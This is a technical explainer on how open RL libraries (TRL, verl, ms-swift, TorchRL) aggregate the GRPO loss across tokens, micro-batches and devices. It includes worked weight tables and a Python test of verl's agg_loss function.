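Cursor and NVIDIA both train agents on long tasks with stale samples, but Cursor removed the division by length and NVIDIA kept it. Cursor's baseline compares several responses to the same question, while the baseline in NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE compares single responses to different questions, where equal token weights are riskier.

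## How the open libraries compute the loss

Cursor and NVIDIA chose their averaging rules deliberately. Many other developers use an open training library's default rule, which can differ from the formula in the paper they cite. In some configurations, the rule depends on how many responses fit on one GPU.

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO code of five open projects. TRL, OpenRLHF and verl are general training libraries, while SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero are attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All five divided the loss by response length, a practice that Liu and colleagues suspect came from pretraining code.

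The SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero teams saw answers grow longer during training. Both used PPO, so the division by length in GRPO's formula could not have caused the growth. However, Liu and colleagues point out that both projects' PPO code contained the same division, so it could still have contributed.

The division usually happens in a small function called `masked_mean`, which multiplies the table of token losses by a mask of ones and zeros, sums the results, and divides by the number of ones. Libraries apply it to each row separately for the sequence-mean rule, which divides by the length of each response, or to the whole table for the token-mean rule, which divides by the total number of tokens. Liu and colleagues switch rules by changing one line, so that the function divides by a constant instead of the count.

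### Current options and defaults

Most libraries now let the user choose how to average the loss. The table covers four of them: TRL from Hugging Face, verl from ByteDance, ms-swift from Alibaba's ModelScope community, and TorchRL from the PyTorch project. The TRL entries follow Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation from June 2026, when version 1.6 was current. The others follow verl's source code from July 2026, ms-swift's *Loss Types* for version 4.4, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* for version 0.11. Bold marks the default in TRL, verl and TorchRL.

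| Library | Setting | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `loss_type` | `grpo` | **`dapo`**, `bnpo` | `dr_grpo` |
| verl | `loss_agg_mode` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | **`token-mean`** | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm`, `seq-mean-token-sum` |
| ms-swift | `loss_type` | `grpo` | `dapo`, `bnpo` | `dr_grpo` |
| TorchRL | `aggregation` | `prompt_mean` | **`token_mean`** | None built in |

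The constant $K$ differs between libraries. TRL and ms-swift use the maximum response length, which defaults to 256 tokens in TRL. In verl, `seq-mean-token-sum` corresponds to $K = 1$, and `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` divides by a number the user can set. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of training settings, gives no default for this number. If the user does not set it, the code divides by the width of the padded table.

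That width may vary. Training code pads short responses with empty positions so that all rows of a table have equal length. If it pads only to the longest response in each table, the divisor depends on the length of that response, and the rule becomes biased. The comments in verl's code therefore advise users to set a constant divisor.

TorchRL users can still apply the constant-divisor rule. With `aggregation="none"`, the library returns the separate token losses, which users can then sum and divide by any constant in their own code.

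Hugging Face advises against TRL's `grpo` option because of the length bias that Liu and colleagues described. TRL's default was `bnpo` until August 2025, when the maintainers added `dapo` and made it the default. Both options compute a token mean, but `bnpo` counts only the tokens in one micro-batch, the part of a batch that a device processes at once. The maintainers had recommended `bnpo` for reproducing DAPO but warned that it was not equivalent when a batch was split into several micro-batches.

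These libraries change quickly, so developers should check the defaults of the version they have installed. For example, version 1.11 of Hugging Face's *TRL* was available by late August 2026.

### Option names and the papers behind them

TRL's `dapo` option divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the whole batch. This differs from the formula in the DAPO paper, which averages per question.

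None of the four libraries has a built-in option for the printed formula. Code that averages over micro-batches would reproduce it if each micro-batch contained all the responses to exactly one question.

TRL's `dr_grpo` option makes only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes. It divides the loss by a constant, but TRL still divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation unless the user also sets `scale_rewards=False`. verl also divides by the standard deviation by default, and the user can turn this off with `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False`.

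TorchRL's `prompt_mean` averages the tokens of each response and then averages over responses, so it is a sequence mean. The "prompt average" of Khatri and colleagues instead weights questions equally.

By default, TRL's `GRPOTrainer` and TorchRL's `GRPOLoss` both use the token mean instead of the original GRPO's sequence mean. TRL also leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model unless the user turns it on. The description "we trained with GRPO in TRL" therefore does not identify the averaging rule unless the paper also gives the library version and the loss setting.

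### How splitting a batch changes the rule

A batch of long responses rarely fits into the memory of one GPU, so the training code splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds up the gradients before the optimiser takes a step. This is called gradient accumulation. It should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once, but with a token mean it does so only if the code uses the right divisor.

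Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900. The token mean over the whole batch gives every token a weight of 1/1,000. Now suppose each answer is in its own micro-batch, and the code takes a token mean in each and averages the two results. The weights become

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{200}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{900}=\frac{1}{1{,}800}.$$

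The user selected a token mean, but these are the weights of the sequence-mean rule. Each token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer.

With several responses per micro-batch, the result lies between the two rules and depends on which responses share a micro-batch. With $M$ micro-batches, each token in micro-batch $m$ has weight $1/(M N_m)$, where $N_m$ is the number of tokens in that micro-batch. The table shows the weights for question A, whose correct answers have 100 and 300 tokens and whose incorrect answers have 200 and 1,000.

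| Micro-batches | 100 (correct) | 300 (correct) | 200 (incorrect) | 1,000 (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1/1,600 | 1/1,600 | 1/1,600 | 1/1,600 |
| 100 with 300, 200 with 1,000 | 1/800 | 1/800 | 1/2,400 | 1/2,400 |
| 100 with 200, 300 with 1,000 | 1/600 | 1/2,600 | 1/600 | 1/2,600 |
| 100 with 1,000, 300 with 200 | 1/2,200 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/2,200 |
| Each alone | 1/400 | 1/1,200 | 1/800 | 1/4,000 |

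The second row happens to match Balanced Aggregation because the correct answers share one micro-batch and the incorrect answers share the other. The fourth row gives tokens in the longest answer the same weight as tokens in the shortest. If the code shuffles responses before splitting the batch, these weights change at random from one update to the next. If it sorts them by length to reduce padding, the weights move toward the sequence-mean rule.

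The same error occurs when several GPUs each compute a token mean for their own responses and then average their gradients.

Hugging Face warns that `bnpo` is equivalent to `grpo` when each device processes one response at a time, so an experiment that compares the two options with this setting uses the sequence mean in both cases. The setting is most likely in runs with very long responses, where memory is scarce and the choice of averaging rule should matter most. Some runs that researchers described as DAPO before TRL's change in August 2025 may therefore have used something close to a sequence mean.

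### Counting tokens before dividing

The solution is to count the tokens in all micro-batches on all devices before computing any gradient. If the total is $N$ and there are $D$ devices, the loss for one micro-batch is

$$L_m = \frac{D}{N}\sum_{(i,t)\,\in\, m}\ell_{i,t}.$$

Each device adds up the gradients of its micro-batches. Training software normally averages these sums over the $D$ devices, and the factor $D$ in the formula cancels the division. In the example with 100 and 900 tokens on two devices, the code multiplies every token loss by 2/1,000, so every token has weight 1/1,000 after averaging over the devices.

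TRL's `dapo` loss uses this method. The code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* divides the summed losses by the batch's average number of tokens per device. The general-purpose trainer that TRL builds on would also have divided the loss by the number of accumulation steps, so the maintainers disabled that division.

In verl, the function that combines the losses accepts a token count for the whole batch. With more than one device, it stops with an error if the count is missing. On a single device, it uses the current micro-batch's count instead, so custom code that omits the batch count can reintroduce the problem of averaging over each micro-batch separately.

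ms-swift provides a `dapo` formula that counts tokens across all devices and a `bnpo` formula that counts tokens in the local batch. The `dapo` formula does not specify whether the count also includes successive micro-batches on the same device. TorchRL's loss function has no input for a global token count, so a user who accumulates gradients must rescale the loss or compute it from the per-token losses.

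The sequence-mean and constant-divisor rules need a similar count if micro-batches contain different numbers of responses. Some training code fills each micro-batch up to a token limit to use memory evenly. One micro-batch might then contain a single response of 16,000 tokens, and another 16 responses of 1,000 tokens. Averaging the two micro-batch means gives the long response a weight of 1/2 and each short one 1/32, while a correct sequence mean gives all 17 responses a weight of 1/17. To get this result, verl's function also accepts the number of responses in the whole batch. TRL avoids the problem by putting the same number of responses in every micro-batch.

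The error can return when TRL uses an optional speed-up that computes the loss with Liger, LinkedIn's library of memory-saving GPU code. In May 2026, the TRL contributor kashif (2026), in *[GRPO] Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path* reported that this version did not receive the batch-wide token count, so it divided by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch and then by the number of accumulation steps. If the 100-token and 900-token answers were in successive micro-batches, their tokens would again have weights of 1/200 and 1/1,800, even with `dapo` selected. The proposed fix was still a draft on May 30 because it depended on an unreleased version of Liger.

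Supervised training had the same problem. In 2024, developers found that widely used code, including Hugging Face's Transformers library, averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those means. Tokens in micro-batches with few tokens therefore counted too much, and splitting a batch changed the result. Transformers now divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch.

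In May 2026, Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected a global token count that was too high. A model trained to predict the next token makes no prediction for the first token in a row, so a row of 100 tokens has at most 99 loss terms. Dividing by too high a count makes the whole update slightly too small but does not change the tokens' relative weights.

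### How often the count is taken

In TRL, the `dapo` loss is divided by the number of tokens in all responses generated in one round. By default, the optimiser takes one step per round. If a user splits the round into four steps, each step still divides by the whole round's token total, so its gradient is about a quarter as large as it would be if the step divided by its own token count.

The `grpo` option averages over the responses in each step, so it does not shrink the gradient in this way. Switching from `grpo` to `dapo` in such a run therefore changes both the relative token weights and the size of the gradient. AdamW largely cancels a constant change in gradient size, but a smaller gradient reaches TRL's default clipping threshold, a norm of 1, less often.

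Using one count for the whole round has the advantage of giving every token generated in the round equal weight, even when the steps contain different numbers of tokens.

### Which tokens the divisor includes

A token can contribute nothing to the loss but still count toward the divisor. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the code uses only 200 of them in the loss. If the code sets the other 800 losses to zero but leaves the mask unchanged, the sequence mean still divides by 1,000. If the code removes the 800 tokens from the mask, the mean divides by 200, and each remaining token gets five times the weight.

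| What the code leaves out of the loss | Library and setting | Does it still count toward the divisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Text returned by tools | TRL | No |
| Tokens at positions where the model was fairly certain | TRL, `top_entropy_quantile` | Yes |
| Responses whose probabilities differ too much between programs | TRL, `sequence_mask` | Yes |
| Tokens whose probabilities have shifted too far | TorchRL, `kl_mask_threshold` | No |
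| Truncated responses | TRL, `bnpo` | No |
| Truncated responses | TRL, `dapo` as introduced in August 2025 | Yes |

An agent's response might contain 300 tokens from the model and 5,000 tokens of search results. The model did not generate the search results, so they should not contribute to the gradient. If they counted toward the response's length, the sequence-mean rule would divide by 5,300 instead of 300, and each token the model wrote would have about one eighteenth of its proper weight. TRL excludes tool outputs from both the loss and the length. Under TRL's constant-divisor rule, the divisor stays the same however much text the tools return.

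TorchRL leaves this choice to the user. Its default mask excludes only the prompt and is meant for single-turn conversations. For longer conversations, PyTorch recommends the `rlhf` mask, which includes only the assistant's tokens.

TRL includes truncated responses in the loss unless `mask_truncated_completions` is enabled. Suppose the longest answer to question A is cut off at a 1,000-token limit and removed from the loss. The other three answers have 600 tokens in total. If all four are in one micro-batch, `bnpo` gives each remaining token a weight of 1/600. The August 2025 version of `dapo` counted the tokens before removing truncated responses, so the weight stayed at 1/1,600. The size of the `dapo` update therefore changes as truncation becomes more or less common during training.

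Under the sequence-mean rule, TRL includes an empty response in the average, so each of the other three responses has a response weight of 1/4. In verl, the weight is 1/3 if the loss function counts the responses itself, because it skips those that are fully masked. If the calling code supplies the number of responses, verl uses that number.

TRL's filter for mismatched probabilities can reduce the influence of long responses under any averaging rule, because it can drop them more often than short ones. The filter applies when a separate program, vLLM, generates the responses. By default, TRL drops a response if its probability in the training program is more than three times its probability in vLLM. Small differences between token probabilities compound, so a 100-token response reaches this limit if its tokens are on average about 1.1% more probable in the training program. For a 1,000-token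 response, about 0.11% is enough.

### Questions with equal rewards

If all responses to a question have the same reward, their tokens can still count toward the divisor, unless the code replaces the question as DAPO does. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.22 gives settings for reproducing DAPO but notes that TRL does not support this replacement. An older ms-swift recipe for DAPO includes it by turning on `dynamic_sample` and allows up to three rounds of resampling.

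Keeping these questions makes the update smaller under all three rules. The sequence-mean and constant-divisor rules, for example, divide by the total number of responses, including the responses to these questions. TRL records the share of responses that come from such questions as `frac_reward_zero_std`, so developers can see how the effect changes during training.

These questions can still affect the model if the loss includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because that penalty applies to every token regardless of its advantage.

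### Penalties and entropy bonuses

The penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually called the KL penalty, sometimes uses a different divisor from the main loss. TRL, however, adds the penalty to each token's loss before averaging, so the same averaging rule applies to both. Switching from the sequence mean to the token mean therefore also strengthens the penalty in long responses relative to short ones.

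TorchRL computes the penalty separately and averages it over every position in the table, including padding. Suppose the table contains answers of 100 and 900 tokens, with the shorter one padded to 900, for a total of 1,800 positions, ignoring the questions. With the default token mean, TorchRL divides the main loss by 1,000 but the penalty by 1,800. If both answers had 500 tokens, both divisors would be 1,000. More uneven answer lengths thus weaken the penalty relative to the main loss.

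Another approach, which verl has a function for, is to subtract the penalty from the reward. The GRPO code then computes the advantage from the sum of the adjusted token rewards. The averaging rule no longer acts on the penalty directly, but long responses accumulate more of it. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.0005 per token, the total reward is 0.95 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.5 for one of 1,000. This favors short answers regardless of the divisor.

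An entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its choices varied. TorchRL includes one by default, with a coefficient of 0.01, and averages it by the same rule as the main loss. Under its sequence-mean option, the bonus therefore has less effect on each token of a long response than of a short one. The default coefficient in verl is zero.

### A test for any library

A developer can find a library's averaging rule by measuring the token weights directly. The combined loss is a weighted sum of the token losses, so its derivative with respect to one token loss is that token's weight. The following code tests verl's function with responses of 100 and 900 tokens:

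```python
import torch
from verl.trainer.ppo.core_algos import agg_loss

mask = torch.zeros(2, 1000)
mask[0, :100] = 1
mask[1, :900] = 1
losses = torch.zeros(2, 1000, requires_grad=True)

agg_loss(losses, mask, "token-mean").backward()
print(1 / losses.grad[0, 0], 1 / losses.grad[1, 0])
```

Both printed numbers should be 1,000. With `seq-mean-token-mean`, they should be about 200 and 1,800. With `seq-mean-token-sum-norm`, both should be 2,000, because the table has two rows and a width of 1,000.

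The test should also cover the case where each response has its own micro-batch. The developer runs the library's normal accumulation procedure, including any division by the number of steps, and compares the weights with those from a single micro-batch.

| Rule in the code | Both responses together | One response per micro-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 1/200 and 1/1,800 | 1/200 and 1/1,800 |
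| Token mean, counted over the batch | 1/1,000 and 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 and 1/1,000 |
| Token mean, counted per micro-batch | 1/1,000 and 1/1,000 | 1/200 and 1/1,800 |
| Constant divisor, $K = 1{,}000$ | 1/2,000 and 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 and 1/2,000 |
| Padded width, trimmed to the longest response | 1/1,800 and 1/1,800 | 1/200 and 1/1,800 |

If all the weights differ from those in the table by the same factor, the library has only rescaled the loss. The ratio between the two weights shows which averaging rule the library uses. It is 9 for a sequence mean and 1 when all tokens have equal weight.

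Some libraries compute and combine the token losses in one function. In that case, the developer can set both advantages to 1, set the current log-probabilities equal to the old ones, and differentiate the loss with respect to the current ones. With the penalty and entropy bonus switched off, each derivative is the negative of that token's weight.

To test how a library treats tool outputs, the developer can mark 400 tokens of the long response as tool text and run the token mean again. The weight of each token in the short response should rise from 1/1,000 to 1/600. If it stays at 1/1,000, the library is still counting the tool text in the divisor.
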